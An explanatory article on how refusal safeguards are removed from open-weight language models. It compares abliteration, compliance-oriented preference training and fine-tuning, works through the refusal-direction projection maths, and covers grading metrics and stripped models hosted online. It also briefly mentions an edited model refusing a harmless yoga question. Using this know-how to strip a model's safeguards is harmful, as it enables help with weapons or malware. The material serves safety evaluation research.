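# Removing safety behaviour from open-weight language models: weight editing, preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning compared

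## Open-weight models and how they are trained to refuse

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on servers under the developer's control, and users reach them through a chat window or a programming interface. Developers of both kinds train most of their models to refuse requests for help with tasks such as building a weapon or writing malware. Anyone who has an open model's weights can change them until the model stops refusing.

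The three main methods for achieving that result are editing the weights by direct calculation, preference optimisation toward compliance, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Compliance here means attempting what the user asked, whether or not the answer is right. The methods differ in the data and computing they need, how deeply they change behaviour, and how much ordinary ability the model loses.

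Developers cannot reliably withdraw a model once its weights are public, because people can keep using and sharing the copies they already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. This is also a problem for governments, because rules that apply at the point of development do not cover copies that someone else has altered, as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) points out.

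### Weights and activations

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Most current models have billions of them. Activations are temporary lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a text, one at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examines a small model with 16 layers and 2,048 entries in each activation. The model uses the final layer's activation to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model refuses when tokens such as those in "I'm sorry" have high probability at the start of the answer.

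Someone who has a model's weights can change either its activations or the weights themselves. A change to the activations lasts only while the code making it runs, whereas a change to the weights is permanent, and the person can save the edited model as an ordinary model file and share it.

### Where in training refusal comes from

During pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, by far the most data of any stage. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse them.

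Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with answers to imitate. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares ways of teaching refusal to base models, classes this as "pure imitation learning". To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests paired with polite refusals. If a refusal opens with the token *r*, the training loss on that token is −log *p*(*r*), where *p*(*r*) is the probability the model currently gives it. The loss is large when the model is unlikely to begin with *r* and close to zero when it is almost certain to. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

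Preference training usually follows. Each request comes with two answers, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO for safety, with a refusal as the chosen answer and the model's own earlier response as the rejected one. It found that refusals written by people, which the model would have been unlikely to produce, raised the refusal rate and made the model forget other things. Refusals that the model had generated under instruction had neither side effect.

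Published checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, show when refusal appears. Labunets tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on 60 prompts. The base version refused few of them, and all four later versions refused nearly all. Refusal was therefore in place by the first of those four, although this comparison cannot show what each stage would have done on its own. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) likewise reports almost no refusal in base checkpoints and reliable refusal after instruction tuning.

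Two experiments suggest that refusal depends partly on training data seen before instruction tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) continued pretraining two copies of a partly trained checkpoint, one on 500 million tokens of web text and the other on 500 million tokens of safety text. Both then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. The web version ended with a refusal rate of 59.0% and the safety version with 69.1%, even though the safety version had not been uniformly ahead before preference training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) taught safety in a separate stage before instruction tuning, and most of the effect survived even when the later tuning contained no safety examples. Earlier data can therefore make refusal more or less durable, at least against ordinary further training.

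Models also refuse when they don't know the answer, but removing safeguards concerns only refusals made for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models on the two kinds of refusal one after the other. Models trained on safety refusals first lost much of their general ability, while those trained in the reverse order kept it.

Released models differ greatly in how often they refuse requests, so the effect of any alteration has to be measured against the particular model's own baseline. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measured a compliance rate of about 70% on harmful requests for the unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Neuwinger and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English. It also refused 31.8% of harmless requests built to resemble harmful ones, though this figure may be too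 high because the safety experts who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct also complied with none of the 200 harmful requests in English, but it complied with 13.7% after they were translated into other languages.

### Refusal inside the model and filters outside it

A company that hosts a model rarely relies on refusal training alone. It can also use separate classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. These safeguards are not part of the model's weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but the filter is a separate program that the person running the model can choose not to use. Casper and colleagues consider such tools valuable but trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

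That leaves the refusal trained into the weights as the main safeguard that travels with every copy.

### Why knowledge outlasts refusal

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, distinguishes what a model could supply from what it is inclined to supply. Training mostly determines the two at different stages. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Safety training comes late and is small by comparison. Training can lower the loss on an example that pairs a question about explosives with an apology by making the model more likely to open with the apology, without removing any of its knowledge of chemistry.

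Labunets adds a reason why the resulting change can be so narrow. When refusal examples start with the same words, each pushes the activations in much the same direction, so the model learns a concentrated change instead of one spread across its capabilities. This explanation comes from a case study of one small model, but it fits the wider finding that refusal depends on only a few directions in a model's activations, a dependence that weight editing exploits.

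The behaviour of unaltered models also suggests that training a model to refuse doesn't remove its knowledge. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. When testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The technical content was identical, so the models must have had the knowledge in both cases. In another 15% of responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Two of the 27 models had already had their safety training deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A model that answers everything may still answer some requests wrongly, so grading methods have to check more than whether the model refused.

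Models generally gain knowledge early in training and learn to refuse later, but they can also learn some dangerous skills at about the same time as refusal. Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This kind of practice belongs to the later stages of training. Such skills are still separate from refusal, so removing refusal does not by itself remove them. A model that never learned a subject cannot explain it even if it stops refusing, and some defences try to use this by filtering the pretraining data.

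### The three routes, and how a jailbreak differs

Weight editing, often called abliteration when applied to refusal, identifies a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. It then alters the weights by calculation, without training, so that they no longer add to the activations in that direction. Preference optimisation toward compliance uses the same kind of preference training as the developer, but ranks compliant answers above refusals. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on requests paired with answers that carry them out, so that it learns to imitate those answers instead of refusing.

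Both kinds of training can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory and computing. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way to reduce both. It freezes the original weights, trains a small set of new ones called an adapter, and adds their combined effect to the originals. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights holds a million numbers, but a correction made by multiplying a 1,000-by-10 table by a 10-by-1,000 table takes only 20,000. The adapter can stay separate or be merged into the model. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a study of safety training data, did both. It used the original model, with the adapter off, as the point of comparison during training, then merged the adapter into the base weights for the final tests.

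A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts with the same refusals, and a host may detect the wording and block it. Jailbreaks work on closed models as well as open ones. Changing the weights requires access to them, but afterwards a plain request is enough.

### Why people remove refusals

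One reason to remove a model's refusals is to find out what it could do in the worst case. If anyone can strip an open-weight model's refusals, testing only the unaltered version understates the risk of releasing it, and Casper and colleagues regard tests on tampered models as necessary for that reason. Tech Against Terrorism included its two stripped models in the benchmark as a worst case. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, had safeguards that allowed help with developing software exploits. The worst case is also getting worse as open models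 catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on these tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Legitimate security work is another motive, because a model often cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which runs the main public repository for open models, responded to an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. The company wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also avoided sending stolen credentials outside the company. This was the standard release, with its refusals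 in place, so the case shows the need for a less restrictive model more than the need for an altered one. Altered models may also be useful to police for simulating possible terrorist attacks, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The developer of one removal tool gave NPR a more political reason, objecting that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable.

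Misuse is another concern. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that the repository hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Some of their makers advertise them for offensive hacking. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count is weak evidence of how many people use the models or how thoroughly the refusals were removed; one uploader claims a remaining refusal rate of 7.5%. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, and in October it took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. However, a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for these purposes, and thousands of such models remain on the site.

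Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone is different. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same story, reports that Woodward also accepts that these models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. In that account, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish weight editing, would like ways to customise a model that keep some of its safeguards, as a middle ground between full developer control and the removal of almost every restriction.

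## How the results of safety removal are measured

A low refusal rate does not show whether an altered model gives good answers, whether it now helps with requests that whoever altered it did not mean to unlock, or whether it can still do ordinary tasks.

### Five quantities

Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, use a separate number for each of these questions. They altered small open-weight models for authorised security work, such as classifying vulnerability reports and repairing flawed code. They then tested the models on authorised security tasks, on ordinary tasks, and on harmful requests outside the authorised work. For an alteration *T*, they define five averages:

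- *R*(*T*), the refusal rate, is the share of security tasks that the altered model declines.
- *A*(*T*), the attempt rate, is the share of security tasks that it tries to carry out.
- *S*(*T*), the task score, is the average correctness of its work on the security tasks, from 0 to 1.
- *G*(*T*) is its average score on the ordinary tasks, also from 0 to 1. Comparing it with the original model's score gives capability retention.
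- *H*(*T*) is the share of harmful requests outside the authorised work that it complies with. A rise in *H* above the original model's level is spillover.

*S* depends on how often a model attempts tasks as well as on its skill. If a refused task scores zero, *S* equals *A* times the average score on the tasks the model attempts. A model that attempts 60% of the tasks and averages 0.80 on those has an *S* of 0.48. If it stops refusing and also averages 0.80 on the remaining tasks, *S* rises to 0.80 without any gain in skill.

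Suppose an alteration produces a model that never refuses but answers every prompt with nonsense. The invented figures below compare this model with the original and with models produced by two other, more useful alterations.

| Invented model | *R* | *A* | *S* | *G* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Answers everything with nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
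| Helps with security work only | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Helps with everything | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

All three altered models have a refusal rate of zero, so *R* does not distinguish them. The nonsense model has the lowest *H*, but only because it cannot help anyone. Its *A* and *H* are both 0 only if the grader judges the content of its answers. Isaac and Gervais describe an attempt as substantively trying the task, which gives the nonsense model an *A* of 0, but their summary of the metrics equates an attempt with a non-refusal, which would give it an *A* of 1. *H* would also rise to 1 if the grader checked only for refusals.

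They also set rules for what an evaluator can claim from each pattern of results. If refusals fall and the task score stays the same, the evaluator can claim only that refusals fell. If *G* falls as well, refusal and competence may share some mechanisms. If removing a random direction from the activations works as well as removing the supposed refusal direction, the experiment has not shown that the refusal direction matters. A rise in *H* means more scope for misuse, although someone who wants a model that answers everything would consider it a success.

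The test sets are small, so these numbers are imprecise. The full test has 60 prompts, of which only ten are harmful requests outside the authorised work. Answering one more of those ten therefore changes a model's *H* by 0.10.

### Three kinds of grader

People can read and label answers, but a study may produce thousands of them, so most researchers rely on automatic graders.

Keyword matching takes the least compute. A program searches each answer for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any answer that contains one as a refusal. A model that outputs only nonsense never uses these phrases, so this test would score its safety behaviour as completely removed.

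Keyword matching can count a jailbreak as successful even when the model hasn't fulfilled the request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models. One translated each request into languages that are rare in training data, then translated the answers back into English. Keyword matching counted this jailbreak as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), whereas a grader with a written rubric accepted only 4 (2.7%). When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's final answers, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The models were unaltered, but keyword matching would make the same error on a model with edited weights.

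A trained classifier is a language model trained on labelled examples to sort or score answers. It can recognise a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases, but its judgements depend on what its training examples counted as harmful or helpful. The classifier in the same study accepted 62.7% of the translation cases, but it rejected every answer to a jailbreak that hides the request in a fictional story. The rubric accepted 37.3% of those answers. The classifier was therefore not consistently stricter or more lenient than the rubric.

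A rubric-based grader is a general-purpose language model that follows written scoring instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a rubric that asks whether the answer is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. With *r* equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with ratings *s* for specificity and *c* for convincingness from 1 to 5, the StrongREJECT score is

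score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8.

An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does nonsense with the lowest rating on both scales. The subtraction is needed because averaging the raw ratings and dividing by 5 would give such nonsense 0.2.

The wording of a rubric can still change what its individual items measure. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for such graders, reproduces the instructions it applies in its StrongREJECT comparison, which count an answer as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant or no specific help. Under this wording, the nonsense model's overall score remains zero. But an evaluator who used the refusal item alone to calculate a refusal rate would report that the model refuses everything, while keyword matching finds no refusals.

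To see which graders agree with people, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored answers 0.484 higher than people did on average, compared with 0.012 for the StrongREJECT rubric. Keyword matching also ranked jailbreaks poorly, with a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, compared with 0.846 for the rubric. A small classifier trained on the rubric's scores reached 0.900, so a classifier can do as well as a rubric when its training labels are good. Most of these answers came from jailbreak attempts, so agreement on them does not guarantee agreement on the output of edited models.

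StrongREJECT also doesn't measure correctness, so a fluent answer full of errors can still be rated specific and convincing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, changed the rubric to rate how correct the answer was. The lowest rating meant that someone following the answer would almost certainly fail, and the highest that they would almost certainly succeed. This comes closer to measuring whether an answer would work in practice, but the grader has to know the subject well enough to spot mistakes.

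Tasks with known answers avoid that problem. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) tests how well original and abliterated models find vulnerabilities in code. It compares the lines a model flags with the lines that are vulnerable, and checks whether the model names the right category of weakness. Unusable answers score zero. To assess code repairs, Isaac and Gervais ran automated tests on a small set of the models' patches.

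A test can also measure a model's knowledge when the model would refuse to answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its first token and took the most probable of the four as the model's answer, even when the model's most likely response was a refusal.

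The attack success rate depends on how many answers are graded per request, whichever grader is used. Many studies count a request as answered if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 50 plain requests from an unaltered Llama 2 model. Keyword matching found at least one apparent success for every request, and the rubric found one for half of them. Comparing a model before and after alteration therefore requires the same number of attempts for both versions.

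### How disclaimers mislead keyword matching

Keyword matching made the opposite error in a check on edited models, where it undercounted non-refusals. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) graded 900 answers to harmful requests, 150 from each of six abliterated models, using both keyword matching and a trained classifier. Keyword matching counted 72.2% of the answers as non-refusals, while the classifier counted 95.7%.

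Most of the disagreements involved answers with disclaimers. An edited model may warn that something is illegal or unethical and then carry out the request. The keyword list included "illegal" and "unethical", so the program counted such answers as refusals. The classifier had a separate category for answers with disclaimers, and Young counted these as non-refusals because the model was still trying to answer.

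Disclaimers cannot explain the whole gap, though. For the edited Qwen2.5-7B, keyword matching labelled 75 of the 150 answers as refusals. The classifier labelled none as refusals and only 34 (22.7%) as disclaimers, so it gave neither label to at least 41 of the 75. Some of these may be ordinary answers about illegal activities that contain a word such as "illegal".

The two methods also often disagreed about which answers were refusals, which the overall percentages don't show. The published rates imply that keyword matching flagged about 250 refusals and the classifier 39, with only 28 in common. Young then tried a stricter keyword list without general safety words, which raised the keyword figure for non-refusals to 96.8%, close to the classifier's 95.7%. But the stricter list found only 11 of the classifier's 39 refusals (28.2%) and flagged about 18 answers that the classifier had counted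 as non-refusals. The totals nearly matched because these extra answers largely offset the refusals it missed. Neither method is a reliable standard for the other, since nobody labelled these answers by hand.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) shows the same cancellation across whole models. It graded 42 edited models with keywords and with WildGuard, a language model trained to judge safety. Over the first 100 tokens of each answer, the keyword refusal rate was on average only half a percentage point higher than WildGuard's. For individual models, however, the two rates differed by an average of 7.0 points, with the keyword rate higher for some models and lower for others. When the keyword search covered the full answers, its refusal rate was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because of words that appeared after the first 100 tokens.

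Agreement was also worse on edited models than on the originals. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, fell from 0.73 to 0.40 in the main set of models. Part of this drop may be a statistical effect, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers belong to one class. Two language-model judges still had a kappa of 0.82. Young's 2026 study also puts empty, repetitive and unreadable answers in a separate class before dividing the rest into refusals and compliance, which would catch the crudest versions of the nonsense model.

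### KL divergence and the first token

Testing every ability of an edited model takes a long time. A quicker check is to measure how far its predictions have moved from the original's on harmless prompts, where its behaviour should stay the same. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. If *P*(*i*) is the original model's probability for token *i* and *Q*(*i*) is the altered model's, then

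*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log [*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the original and 0.6 and 0.4 after the alteration. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

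In Young's 2025 study, the KL figure is an average over 100 harmless prompts and covers only the first token of each answer. That is cheap to compute, since the model never has to write out the answer, but it leaves out nearly everything the model would go on to write. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes token probabilities, sets out the relevant identity. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, given the text before it:

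*D*(whole answer) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[*D*(token *t*)].

The first token of a 300-token answer supplies one of 300 terms. An edited model can begin its answer to an arithmetic problem exactly as it did before the edit and then make an error in the third step.

A higher first-token KL divergence also does not reliably mean more damage. In the 2025 study, an edited Mistral model had a KL divergence of 0.317 and lost almost nothing on grade-school arithmetic, while an edited Yi model had a KL divergence of 0.248 and lost 18.8 percentage points. A change in wording raises KL divergence even if the new answer is just as good.

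Young's 2026 study adds a measure that covers whole answers. The original model answers 350 harmless prompts, the altered model assigns a probability to every token of those answers, and the measure is the average drop in log-probability per token. This can reveal changes late in an answer. But because the altered model only scores the original model's text, the measure does not show what happens after the altered model makes a mistake and continues from there.

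### Combining safety and ability

A person trying to misuse a model needs it to comply with dangerous requests and to be capable of fulfilling them, so researchers often want one figure that reflects both. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, multiply the rate at which a model complies with such requests by its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They call the product an estimate of "effective dangerous capabilities", and the difference in this estimate between the altered and original models is the safety gap.

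They would rather have measured correct answers to realistic dangerous questions directly, but they know of no such benchmark with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous. The product of compliance rate and accuracy is a substitute, and it relies on the multiple-choice questions fairly representing the requests a malicious user would make. It also doesn't show whether the requests a model agrees to are the ones it can answer well. If keyword matching supplied the compliance rate, the nonsense model could score about 0.25 instead of zero, because that is the accuracy of guessing among four options.

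Another version of the product multiplies the attack success rate by retained utility, which is the altered model's score on a general test divided by the original's. For example, a hypothetical model X that answers 90% of harmful requests and keeps 70% of its original ability scores 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. A hypothetical model Y that answers 65% and keeps 98% scores 0.65 × 0.98 = 0.64. The scores are nearly equal, even though X has lost far more of its general ability. If the success rate is an average StrongREJECT score, the product may also count the same damage twice, because vague or incoherent answers already lower that score.

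The alternative is to set a limit on lost utility and compare success only among the models that stay within it. A 10% limit excludes X and keeps Y. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *TamperBench* when they search for the most harmful version of each model they tamper with. They discard any version whose score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by more than 10% of the original score. For a model that starts at 59%, the lowest acceptable score is about 53%. When they removed the limit and maximised the StrongREJECT score alone, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Its StrongREJECT score made it look harmful, but it had lost much of the ability that would make it useful to an attacker.

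The choice of limit can decide the result. With a limit of 30%, X would qualify and beat Y by 0.90 to 0.65. Hossain and colleagues accept that an attack can succeed without meeting their limit, and use it mainly to stop the search from producing models that do well only on the safety test.

A relative limit also ignores how capable the model was to begin with. If X started with an accuracy of 0.80 and Y with 0.40, X would still score 0.56 after its loss and Y only 0.39. Someone judging the danger from a particular release would have more reason to worry about X, the model that the 10% limit excludes, so absolute accuracy is more informative for that purpose than the share retained. The limit is better suited to testing whether a method can remove refusals without much loss of capability.

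Which ability the limit protects also matters. In the *TamperBench* experiments, when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports using MMLU-Pro as a warning sign, but a limit on MMLU-Pro alone would miss cases where another ability fell while MMLU-Pro held steady, and these figures don't show how common those cases were.

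## Weight editing: taking out the direction linked to refusal

Weight editing requires harmful and harmless requests, but no example answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for activations with only two.

### Concepts as directions

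An activation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with one axis per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many of the concepts a model uses correspond to directions in this space. If there is a direction for French, activations lie further along it when the text is in French. The direction doesn't have to line up with any one axis, so there may be no single number that represents French.

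The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If *r* is a unit vector, meaning that its length is 1, *h*·*r* measures how far an activation *h* lies along the direction of *r*. For two unit vectors, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A simple way to estimate the direction is to run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Features that vary at random within both sets tend to cancel out, leaving the systematic differences between them. For example, if the harmful requests average (3, 5) and the harmless ones (0, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

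Besides being harmful, harmful requests are ones the model is about to refuse, and they often use different words from harmless requests. Any of these differences could contribute to *r*, so the calculation doesn't show what the direction means.

### Removing a direction by projection

Directional ablation subtracts the part of an activation that lies along *r* and keeps the rest:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*.

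This is a projection, because it moves the activation to the nearest point with nothing along *r*. For *h* = (2, 1) and *r* = (0.6, 0.8), the steps are:

- *h*·*r* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
- The part along *r* is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
- *h*′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

As a check, *h*′·*r* = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A second ablation would therefore change nothing.

The first number in the activation has also fallen, from 2 to 0.8. If that number measured something useful, such as whether the text is about chemistry, the edit has weakened it as well. The size of the loss depends on how much the feature overlaps with *r*. An activation that contains only the chemistry feature, (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.6 with *r*. Ablation turns it into (0.64, −0.48), so the chemistry reading falls from 1 to 0.64. In general, a feature whose cosine with *r* is *c* keeps 1 − *c*² of its reading.

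A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because a real model has many more dimensions and unrelated directions in it are usually almost perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the cosine expected by chance at 0.012 for OLMo-3-7B. A feature with that much overlap would lose about one part in 7,000, while one with a cosine of 0.5 would lose a quarter.

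Ablation can also damage a model because it sets every activation's position along *r* to zero, even if zero is not a normal value for that model. In the example above, the harmless average lies 0.8 along *r* and the harmful average 5.8, so zero is close to harmless. If the two values were 50 and 55, zero would be far from both. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, describe something like this in a recurrent network, a different design from most current language models. After ablation, the network produced strings of meaningless characters. When they moved its activations to the harmless average along *r* rather than to zero, it wrote coherent text. "Affine" in the title means that the amount of refusal is measured from a reference point that need not be zero.

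### Why editing the weights makes the change permanent

Changing the weights once can have the same effect as ablating the activations every time the model runs, because of how a transformer, the usual design for language models, builds up its activations. Each token has a running total, and each layer adds its output to it. That output is the sum of the columns of a table of weights, each scaled by an amount that depends on the current text.

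Suppose one column is (2, 1) and the current text calls for three times that column. The layer adds (6, 3), which ablation then reduces to (2.4, −1.8). Someone could instead ablate the column itself once, turning it into (0.8, −0.6). The layer would then add 3 × (0.8, −0.6), which is also (2.4, −1.8). The results match whatever multiple the text calls for. For a whole table *W*, the edit is

*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*),

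where *r*ᵀ*W* lists the dot product of *r* with each column.

If the running total starts with nothing along *r* and no part of the model adds anything along *r*, the total stays at zero in that direction. Arditi and colleagues use this to prove that editing every table that writes to the total is equivalent to ablating the activations throughout. The edited tables are the same size as before, so the usual software runs the model without additional code.

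Like a LoRA adapter, the edit changes a table of weights by adding the product of two thin tables. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table, the thin tables are 1,000 by 1 and 1 by 1,000, which makes this the smallest correction of that form. The numbers in them come from a formula rather than from training.

### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some had learned to refuse through preference training and others through supervised fine-tuning alone. For each model, they looked for one direction that passed two tests.

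The researchers tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal by ablating it and giving each model 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including malware, fraud and physical harm. They checked the answers against a list of refusal phrases and used a classifier to detect unsafe content. The unaltered models refused nearly all the requests. After ablation, they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers.

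To test whether the direction was sufficient to cause refusal, they added it to the models' activations on 100 harmless requests that the models normally answered. The models began to refuse. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous.

Both tests changed the activations directly, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between the direction and refusal. But if the models were fragile, a random direction might have had similar effects. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested this in eight models. Adding a model's own refusal-linked direction to harmless prompts raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39, while random directions of the same size changed it by at most 0.02. Random directions still had less effect when they were enlarged to disturb the model's harmless answers as much as the refusal-linked direction did, as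 measured by KL divergence.

Arditi and colleagues also used a trained classifier to measure attack success rates on a separate set of 159 harmful requests. The results show that the direction was not always necessary for refusal. The system prompt supplied with Llama 2, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, contains explicit safety guidelines.

| Model | Original, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
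|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its system prompt in place, the edited Llama 2 70B still gave no harmful answer to more than 95% of the requests. This offers little protection in practice, since whoever runs an open-weight model also controls the system prompt. But it suggests that Llama 2 could still decline requests when *r* was absent from its activations. The safety guidelines may not be the whole explanation, because further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the two families differ more generally in how they respond to system prompts.

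They described their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find such directions. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect and left open what it represented, which might equally have been harm or danger.

### Several directions that control refusal

A model may have more than one direction whose removal stops refusals. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effect on behaviour instead of by averaging activations. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

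Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basic directions. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone covers a quarter of the plane, so it includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). They found cones with up to five basic directions, all at right angles to one another, in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time.

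The figure of five does not mean there are five separate refusal mechanisms. As the cones gained dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models. Even a cone in which every direction works could reflect a single mechanism. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the diagonal between them. If only the diagonal mattered, removing either vector would still weaken the component along it.

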